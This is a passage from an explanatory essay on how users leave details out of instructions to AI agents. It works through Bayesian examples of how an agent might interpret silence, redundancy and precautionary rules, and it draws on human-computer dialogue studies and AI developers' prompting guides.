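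Short messages are therefore poor evidence that a user and a machine have learned to understand each other. The mistakes didn't reliably reveal that the partner was a machine either, as 59% of people paired with the humanlike version thought it was human, compared with 12% for the ordinary version. People saw the result of every turn, but could have blamed mistakes on the difficult pictures or a careless student. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways from the start, as two copies of one model would. GPT-5 was running with little reasoning, so today's models may do better.

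Models don't necessarily become briefer when a designer only asks them to be concise. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models matched baskets over five rounds. When the prompt told them to be informative but concise, pairs of GPT-5.5 averaged 710 words per round. A prompt that told them to shorten their descriptions over time cut this by about three-quarters, and accuracy in the last round was still 97.5%. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including the format of the replies. A machine that stays wordy may lead its users to add redundant detail, since people in the shape experiments picked up redundancy from their partners.

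### Signs that the machine has understood

In *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023) tested how people respond to evidence of whether an agent understands them. Ninety students each took turns with a simulated agent ordering supplies for a company. The agent always used the less popular of two acceptable names, such as "sofa" for a couch, and the student later had to order the same item. The agent always recognised the name it had used, but the researchers varied whether it recognised the more popular one.

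| How often the agent understood the popular name | Students who used the agent's word |
|---|---|
| Always | 66.5% |
| Half the time | 72.2% |
| Never | 76.4% |
| Control group that never saw the agent's words | 21.7% |

The percentages are shares of students' responses for items with two names. Another 30 students formed the control group.

Whether people saw the agent fail or succeed in understanding the popular name changed their word choice by only ten percentage points (p < .04). Seeing the agent's word beforehand raised people's use of it by at least 45 points. Ostrand and colleagues conclude that people's existing assumptions about agents affect their choice of words much more than what they observe. But some of the 45-point increase is probably ordinary copying, which also happens between people, and the experiment had no human partner for comparison.

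Repeating the agent's word limits what a student can learn, just as stating every detail does. Someone who always types "sofa" never finds out that the agent also understands "couch". Students whose agent always understood the popular name used the agent's word for about two-thirds of the 23 items, so on average they saw it understand a different word at most eight times.

The amount of copying didn't change reliably between the first, middle and last thirds of the session. Ostrand and colleagues take this to mean that students adapted almost immediately. But learning within the first few orders would be hard to see in averages over a third of the session, so feedback may still have had some gradual effect.

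Errors can also interrupt people as they settle on a vocabulary. In a simulated human–computer conversation, Koulouri, Lauria and Macredie (2014), in *Do (and say) as I say*, found that the range of words gradually shrank and became stable. When the user or the system made an error, this narrowing stopped for a while and users tended to introduce new words. Koulouri and colleagues think users reused words partly as a deliberate strategy to make up for having less visual information. People also copy real systems. Stoyanchev and Stent (2009), in *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, found that users of Let's Go!, a real spoken system, adopted its way of stating times.

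Replacing a word helps only if that word caused the error. If the machine lacked a fact, such as which of two doors the user meant, changing "door" to "entrance" would not supply it. The robot users who specified a turn in degrees without naming the goal made the same kind of mistake.

### Mistakes that the user can't see

Users who can't see what a machine has done have to rely on its messages. In *Exploring Miscommunication and Collaborative Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction*, Koulouri and Lauria (2009) had 16 people type directions to guide a robot through a simulated town. Another participant secretly controlled the robot and could see only its immediate surroundings. Ten users had a small window showing that area, and the other six had only the map and the robot's messages.

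Pairs without the window took longer and used more words. The extra words came mainly from the people playing the robot, who had to describe more of what was happening. With only six such pairs, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that removing the view increased what the robot's side had to say more than it increased the detail in users' directions. If the robot had said less, users might not have known about a wrong turn. Koulouri and Lauria recorded wrong turns separately from users' corrections because users didn't always notice a mistake when it happened.

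People who ask language models for finished work are often in a similar position. Someone who asks for a research report usually doesn't know what a correct one would contain, whereas participants in the image experiment could see the right answer beside every attempt.

Suppose the shop manager regularly asks an agent for a catalogue without mentioning that one supplier's prices are confidential. The manager thinks the agent is equally likely to be careful and always leave these prices out, or careless and include them half the time. The manager receives five catalogues and notices nothing wrong.

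If the manager would have spotted any confidential price, five clean catalogues are strong evidence that the agent is careful. A careless agent that leaks a price in half its catalogues would produce five clean ones only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the chance that this agent is careless falls from 50% to about 3%. But if the manager only glances at the catalogues and would notice one leak in ten, each catalogue from a careless agent would seem fine 95% of the time, and all five would seem fine 77% of the time. The chance that this agent is careless should then fall only to about 44%.

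A manager who treats "I saw no problem" as "there was no problem" will become more confident with each catalogue and see less reason to mention the prices, although the risk of a leak hasn't changed. Experience can therefore strengthen a wrong belief when the user doesn't check the result for the detail they left out.

This suggests that practice will improve some parts of an instruction more than others. Users should soon learn to specify the length or layout of a document, because they can see at once when these are wrong. They should take longer to learn to state confidentiality rules, limits on scope or the purpose of the work. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

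Even after a user corrects a belief about what the model understands, an update to the model can make the new belief wrong. The user would have to leave out a detail and check the result again to find out.

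## What an agent should infer when it does not know what the speaker assumed

When a user leaves a detail out of an instruction, the agent usually can't tell why. The user may not care about the detail, or may have trusted the agent to supply it. A detail the user includes is ambiguous too, because it could be a firm wish or a precaution against a machine that takes everything literally. To choose between these readings, the agent has to estimate both what the user wants and how capable the user thought it was.

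Bayes' rule combines the two estimates:

P(goal, belief | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | goal, belief) × P(goal) × P(belief)

Here "belief" means believed competence, or what the speaker thought the agent could do. The agent computes the right-hand side for every pairing of a goal with a belief, then scales the results so they add up to 1. The first term on the right is the chance that a speaker with that goal and belief would give this instruction, which the mention-or-omit rule described earlier can help estimate. The other two terms are how likely each goal and each belief is before the agent reads the instruction.

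Multiplying P(goal) by P(belief) assumes that the two are independent. But people who think an agent is limited may give it only simple jobs, so a complicated request is some evidence that the speaker thinks the agent is capable. An agent with enough data could allow for this by using P(belief | goal) in place of P(belief).

Language researchers already use models in which a listener considers why a speaker chose certain words. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes how these models handle uncertainty about what the speaker knows. If someone reports that guests ate "some" of the pizza, listeners usually infer that they didn't eat all of it. The inference is weaker if the speaker saw only crumbs on a plate and never looked in the box.

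*BASIS* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI assistants. In one example, a user sees an error saying that a software package can't be found and asks the assistant to reinstall it, when the real problem is that the wrong working environment is active. The user's false belief here is about the task, while the formula above deals with beliefs about the agent, and a user can be wrong about both.

### What silence means

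Suppose the shop manager asks an agent to pack an order and doesn't mention whether to arrange the glasses in the same sequence as on the invoice. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the sequence matters. The table gives invented figures for how often two kinds of speaker would mention it and what the agent should conclude if they don't.

| The speaker expects | Mentions it if it matters | Mentions it if it doesn't | Chance that it matters, given silence |
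|---|---|---|---|
| A literal listener | 95% | 20% | 6% |
| A capable listener | 40% | 5% | 39% |

A speaker who expects a literal listener says nothing about the sequence 5% of the time when it matters and 80% of the time when it doesn't. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, so if this speaker says nothing, the chance that the sequence matters is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or 6%. A speaker who expects a capable listener says nothing 60% of the time when the sequence matters and 95% of the time when it doesn't, so the chance is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95), or 39%.

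If the agent thinks the two kinds of speaker are equally common, the answer is 27%. This is higher than the midpoint of 6% and 39% because people who expect a capable listener leave more out, so the manager's silence raises the chance that the manager is one of them from 50% to 65%.

These differences can change what the agent should do. Suppose arranging the glasses takes four minutes, and leaving them unarranged when the sequence matters wastes 20 minutes. Arranging them is then worthwhile if the chance that the sequence matters is above 20%. An agent that assumes the manager expects a literal listener will skip the work, but one that allows for both kinds of speaker will do it.

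The speaker's beliefs about the listener make much less difference when the speaker does mention the sequence. The chance that the sequence matters is then 83% if the speaker expects a literal listener and 89% if they expect a capable one.

The figures for a speaker who expects a capable listener could also describe someone who forgets things. The agent can decide what to do about the glasses without knowing which it is. The distinction matters more for getting fuller instructions next time, because a forgetful user needs a reminder, while a trusting one needs to know what the agent can't work out.

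### Clues in the rest of the instruction

The agent can learn more about the speaker from the details the instruction does contain. Suppose the job has four other features, each with the same mention rates as the sequence and a 50% chance of mattering. A speaker who expects a literal listener would mention each feature 57.5% of the time, and a speaker who expects a capable listener would mention it 22.5% of the time. Each mention therefore multiplies the odds that the speaker expects a literal listener by about 2.6, and each omission multiplies them by about 0.55.

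If the manager mentions three of the four, there is a 90% chance that they expect a literal listener. Their silence about the sequence then leaves only an 11% chance that it matters, so the agent can skip it. If they mention none of the four, the chance that the sequence matters is 37%.

Some details are much better evidence than others of what the speaker assumed about the agent. Almost everyone states the delivery address, whatever they think of the agent, so an address reveals little. An instruction to pick up each glass before wrapping it reveals far more. If 30% of speakers who expect a literal listener would include this step, and 1% of other speakers would, then hearing it multiplies the odds that the speaker expects a literal listener by 30.

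The calculation treats each mention as separate evidence, but one habit can produce several mentions. A user may give redundant detail to everyone, copy the agent's wordy style, or paste in someone else's template. In each case, an agent that counts details will be too sure that the user has a low opinion of its abilities, and will then infer too much from what the user leaves out.

### Advice for one choice or for many

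Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, built and tested a listener that jointly infers what the speaker wants and how independently the speaker expects it to act.

In their example, a guide helps someone to pick mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that spots are worth one point. An instruction is best for the patch in front of them but useless in a patch without that mushroom. A description also helps in patches that the guide will never see. The speaker chooses the words with the highest value of

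U = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

where H is the number of choices the listener will make. If H is 1, only the present patch counts. As H grows, the speaker has more reason to describe.

A listener who knows how speakers choose between instructions and descriptions can infer how many choices the speaker had in mind, H. An instruction suggests the speaker was thinking about only one, so the listener should generalise cautiously from it, while a description suggests the speaker was also considering later choices. The listener considers several values of H, works out what the speaker's words would imply about the rewards under each, and weights the answers by how well each value explains those words.

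The researchers tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. Each tourist would visit one patch that the participant could see, then zero, one or three that the participant couldn't see. People favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions when there were more, and 96 of the 99 used both.

Sumers and colleagues then gave the 2,772 messages to several simulated listeners and measured how well each would choose in patches it hadn't seen. Perfect choices would average 1.75 points.

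| Simulated listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the words at face value | 0.79 |
| Always assumes the same H (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Infers H from the message | 0.94 |

The listener that inferred H did better than the one that knew it, but only by 0.01 points. Sumers and colleagues say this is because people didn't follow the theory exactly, and some wrote as if the tourist had more or fewer patches ahead than the itinerary showed. The H that a speaker seemed to have in mind was therefore a slightly better guide to the message than the true H. When the listeners went on to learn from their own choices, however, knowing the true H was better.

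This supports the method more than it supports any estimate of how users see AI agents, because the participants were advising tourists, had accurate information about the itinerary, and could say only what the menus allowed. H also measures how many choices the listener will face, not how well it can fill gaps. The two may often go together, since people tend to supervise an agent closely when they doubt it. If an agent receives only step-by-step orders, the speaker could therefore be expecting to be there for the next step, expecting a literal listener, or both.

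### Precautions that look like preferences

An agent can also misread the details that an over-specified instruction includes. Suppose the manager writes "use exactly two sheets of paper per glass". One manager in ten wants exactly two, perhaps because paper is running out, and the rest would accept any sensible wrapping. Those who want exactly two say so 90% of the time, whatever they think of the agent. The others give a number 70% of the time if they expect a literal listener, because it might otherwise use one sheet or ten, and 5% of the time if they expect a capable one.

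The instruction then has a 67% chance of being a firm preference if the speaker expects a capable listener, but only 13% if the speaker expects a literal one. If the two kinds of speaker are equally common, the chance is 21%.

The difference matters only when following the instruction causes trouble, for example when the order includes a large decanter that needs four sheets. If treating a precaution as a rule would waste ten minutes and breaking a real rule would waste 20, the agent should use four sheets when the chance that the instruction is a real rule is 13% or 21%, and keep to two when it is 67%. If breaking a rule would lose 200 minutes, as with a rule never to delete customer records, the agent should obey even at 13%, although the instruction was probably a precaution meant for a weaker machine.

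Companies that develop language models have met this problem in their own instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent's system prompt (standing instructions that precede any user's request) used to tell the model to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic added this rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments, although it knew that some users and some complex code needed longer ones. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code.

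Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the removed text may still have been useful, because Anthropic moved some guidance into separate files that the model opens when it needs them, and coding tests may not show whether users got the style of comment they wanted.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly warns that older prompts often over-specify the process because earlier models needed more help, and that keeping those instructions can make answers mechanical. It advises developers to save words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that self-checking instructions carried over from prompts for earlier models can make Claude Opus 5 check its work too much. Such instructions reflect what the developer believed about an earlier model.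 The developer may think highly of the new model but not have updated the prompt, so an instruction's age could help an agent decide how to read it.

One prompt may also reflect the beliefs of several people. Anthropic found requests in which the system prompt, a guidance file and the user's message contained conflicting instructions about comments and documentation. An agent that treats all of this text as coming from one speaker could mistake a developer's old precaution for the user's wish.

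Giving a reason makes a rule much easier to interpret. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a developer who wants no ellipses explains that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. From this explanation, a model can infer that it should also avoid other symbols that are hard to pronounce, and that it can use ellipses if the user asks for a printed version, neither of which follows from the rule "never use ellipses" alone.

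### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of speaker

If an agent has to choose one assumption about the speaker, it would help to know which mistake is worse. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied the related question of whether a robot should assume that a person is trying to teach it.

In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who isn't thinking about the robot will walk on the grass half the time, while a person who wants to teach the robot will always do so. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person stays on the pavement. If the robot assumes the person isn't teaching, it should infer a one-in-three chance that the grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is teaching, it will infer with certainty that the grass is forbidden.

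If a person stays on the pavement, a robot can infer a lot from this if the person would otherwise have made a point of showing it that it could leave the pavement, and much less if the person wasn't thinking about the robot at all. The same applies when a person leaves a detail out of an instruction.

Milli and Dragan call a robot "literal" if it assumes no teaching. It still draws inferences from what people do, so it isn't a literal listener that fills no gaps. They prove that, when person and robot share the same goal, the four possible pairings always rank as follows, from best to worst, although neighbouring pairings can tie:

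1. The person teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot assumes no teaching.
3. The person doesn't teach and the robot assumes no teaching.
4. The person doesn't teach and the robot assumes teaching.

The proof has three steps. The first pairing is at least as good as the second because the robot responds optimally to someone who teaches. The second is at least as good as the third because a person who tries to teach this robot does no worse than one who doesn't. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the robot again responds optimally to the person it has. So wrongly assuming that someone is teaching leaves the pair no better off, and usually worse off, than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

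Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One group played only for themselves. The other group knew that a learner would watch their moves and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. A simulated robot then had to work out which colours were safe.

As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did badly with people who were playing for themselves. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. This was partly because people taught inconsistently. Only 70% of those trying to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the model of ordinary play. In simulations with that mixture, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90%, but it should still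 have beaten the other robot, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A more accurate model of people didn't solve the problem. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. Suppose users with goal B usually give a signal that only they give, but sometimes give one that users with goal A also give. A model that predicts how often the first signal appears will score well on prediction, but that signal is already easy to interpret. Interpreting the shared signal requires knowing the ratio of A users to B users among those who give it, and a model with a worse overall score may get that ratio right. Similarly, an agent could accurately predict the length of users' requests and still be poor at interpreting what they leave out.

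In the invoice example, which mistake is worse depends on the times involved. The proof doesn't settle the question because both speakers are thinking about the listener. With the figures above, wrongly assuming a speaker who expects a literal listener wastes an average of 3.7 minutes after a silence, and the opposite mistake wastes 2.8. If arranging the glasses took seven minutes instead of four, the averages would be 0.7 and 5.8. An agent that can estimate these times therefore has good reason to keep both kinds of speaker in mind.

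### What people learn about a speaker who says too much or too little

Human listeners also adjust to individual speakers, but they seem to learn more from someone who says too little than from someone who says too much. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus ran four online experiments with 32 to 34 people each (*Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, 2016). Participants listened to two speakers asking for one of four pictures, then read new instructions and guessed which speaker had given each one.

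In the first experiment, the four pictures included a pair such as a big cake and a small cake. One speaker said "the big cake" and the other said just "the cake", which could have meant either one. Participants later attributed about 84% of instructions that used new size words, such as "tall" or "skinny", to the speaker who had been specific.

Participants might simply have learned that one speaker used more words. The second experiment tested this with useless adjectives, such as "the green car" when both cars were green. Participants attributed 68% of these descriptions to the speaker who had said too little, although that speaker had never used an adjective. The figure rose to 88% when the researchers asked another group to pay attention to how clear the speakers were. Most listeners had evidently learned that this speaker didn't give enough information, regardless of how many words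 the speaker used.

The third experiment tested what happens when a speaker says too much. All four pictures showed different things, so "the cake" was enough and "the big cake" was redundant. The new instructions were either exactly enough ("the wide bottle") or too much ("the wide green bottle"). Participants showed no reliable tendency to attribute the overly detailed ones to the speaker who had earlier said too much. In the fourth experiment, the researchers cut recordings short so that the extra word sometimes left the listener unable to identify the picture, and the results were nearly identical.

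Participants had noticed the difference between the speakers. In a follow-up where every adjective was redundant, they credited 85% of the longer instructions to the wordy speaker. But they didn't conclude that this person would be unhelpfully detailed in other ways. Pogue and colleagues suggest that redundant words are so common that listeners learn little about the speaker from them, whereas leaving out a necessary word is unusual in such simple tasks.

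An agent could reason in the same way. If people use redundant descriptions about 30% of the time with other people, one unnecessary colour word is hardly evidence that a user thinks the agent is stupid. An instruction that omits something essential may be stronger evidence of what the user assumed, but only in tasks where people rarely leave such things out. The great majority of coding requests contain little information, so an agent can infer almost nothing about a particular user from a sparse one.

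The comparison with AI agents is loose because participants were judging human speakers and had to identify who was talking, not what the person wanted. An agent that serves the same user for months would also have far more evidence than 20 short recordings provide.

### Can simulated users supply the missing numbers?

To use the formula with real users, a developer needs to know how common each belief is and how people with each belief write. Developers can estimate this cheaply through simulation, with one language model playing the user and another playing the assistant. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) ran such simulations on a large scale in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, and their results show why developers should be cautious about these estimates.

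The researchers produced 23,400 conversations using 13 pairings of models. They gave the simulated user a short description, such as outgoing, lonely or new to AI, and varied the assistant's style and memory. Software then labelled each message for whether its writer treated either party as having a mind. Examples included asking the assistant "What do you think?" and confiding in it.

On average, nine of the 13 descriptions increased the share of user messages that treated the assistant this way. Anxiety about close relationships had the largest effect, at 13.4 percentage points, and descriptions of the user's relationship with AI had the smallest. Little experience of AI and long experience both raised the share slightly, while trust in AI had no significant effect. If these results held for people, an agent could infer little from a user's experience with AI about whether they see it as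 having a mind.

But the results depended heavily on the model playing the user. The average share ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% across those models, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% across assistant models. The effect of anxiety was 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. The simulated users' median message length ranged from 56 to 183 words, while the median prompt in the WildChat logs is under 20 words. If a developer used such conversations to estimate how much people leave out, the estimate would depend mostly on which model played the user.

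In half of the conversations, the assistant had five facts about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions. With two of the four models, simulated users asked how the assistant knew these facts in 9.4% and 7.7% of their messages. Changing the assistant's style to be flattering or to encourage independence made almost no difference to how simulated users treated it. Style may matter more to real people, however. Yan and colleagues cite a parallel study in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to real users than to simulated ones.

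Even a realistic simulation of this kind would leave P(belief) unknown. The message labels record what a message expresses, and someone can ask a chatbot what it thinks without believing that it thinks. A user can also treat an assistant as having a mind without expecting it to guess where the "fragile" label goes. Nobody measured how much task detail the simulated users gave or how capable they considered the assistant. Telling a language model to act like a trusting user shows how that model portrays trust. Only an experiment with people can show whether trusting users leave out more detail.

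### Asking, stating an assumption or warning in advance

An agent that is unsure what a silence means can ask the user, or it can make an assumption and say so. In the invoice example, the chance that the sequence matters is 27% when the agent knows nothing about the speaker. Suppose a question takes one minute of the manager's time, and a note saying "I didn't follow the invoice order" takes 15 seconds to read. Suppose also that if the manager objects to the note, the box can be repacked with six minutes' work instead of 20.

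| What the agent does | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Ignores the sequence | 5.4 |
| Follows the invoice without asking | 4.0 |
| Asks, then acts on the answer | 2.1 |
| Ignores the sequence and leaves a note that the manager always reads | 1.9 |
| Ignores the sequence and leaves a note that the manager reads half the time | 3.6 |

Asking and leaving a note work about equally well when the manager reads every note. Asking becomes better when notes often go unread or mistakes are hard to undo, and worse when the manager is away from their desk. If asking takes more than about three minutes, the agent would do better to follow the invoice without asking.

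OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask where earlier models would have made an assumption, and can therefore stop when users expect it to continue. The guide suggests telling the model to finish all the work it already has permission to do before asking, so that the user can approve a concrete result. That work then doesn't have to wait for an answer, and the question is probably easier to answer because the user can see what is at stake. The GPT-5.5 guide suggests asking only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create a meaningful risk, and keeping the question narrow.

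Both remedies depend on the agent noticing the gap, which research agents often fail to do. The formula has the same limitation, since an agent can't calculate the chance that the invoice sequence matters unless it has thought of the invoice. But a note has an advantage because, if it reports what the agent did in enough detail ("the catalogue lists prices from all four suppliers"), it may alert the user to a problem the agent never considered.

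Telling users at the start what the agent can and can't do changes the instruction itself. In the example, with the two kinds of speaker equally common, 16% of all instructions omit the sequence when it matters. If the agent tells everyone that it can't know a customer's preferences about the sequence, and nine in ten users then write as they would for a literal listener, that share falls to 5%. But the share of instructions that mention the sequence when it doesn't matter rises from 6% to 9%.

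Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022), in *Embrace your incompetence!*, argue that speech systems should signal their limits as people do. They blame much of users' disappointment on polished, humanlike voices that suggest more ability than the system has. They propose adding hesitations, words like "might" and other signs of uncertainty, and cite evidence that listeners recognise such signs in synthetic voices and don't find the voices less natural.

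In their paper, they argue for a design but don't test whether these signs improve what users say. Hesitations had no clear effect on people's descriptions in the later voice-agent experiment, perhaps because "um" doesn't show which ability is in doubt.

More specific information about a machine seems to help more. People directing the robot butler HERB began to write explicit sequences after the researchers explained why its planning was slow. In its guide, Anthropic asks users to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how their organisation works, which distinguishes general ability from common ground. An agent can be even more specific by saying that it has the current order but no record of earlier ones.

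Users may still ignore or forget such a notice, as many did in the image-generation experiment. The agent might do better to mention the limit when it matters, such as when a user asks it to pack the box "the same way as last week".
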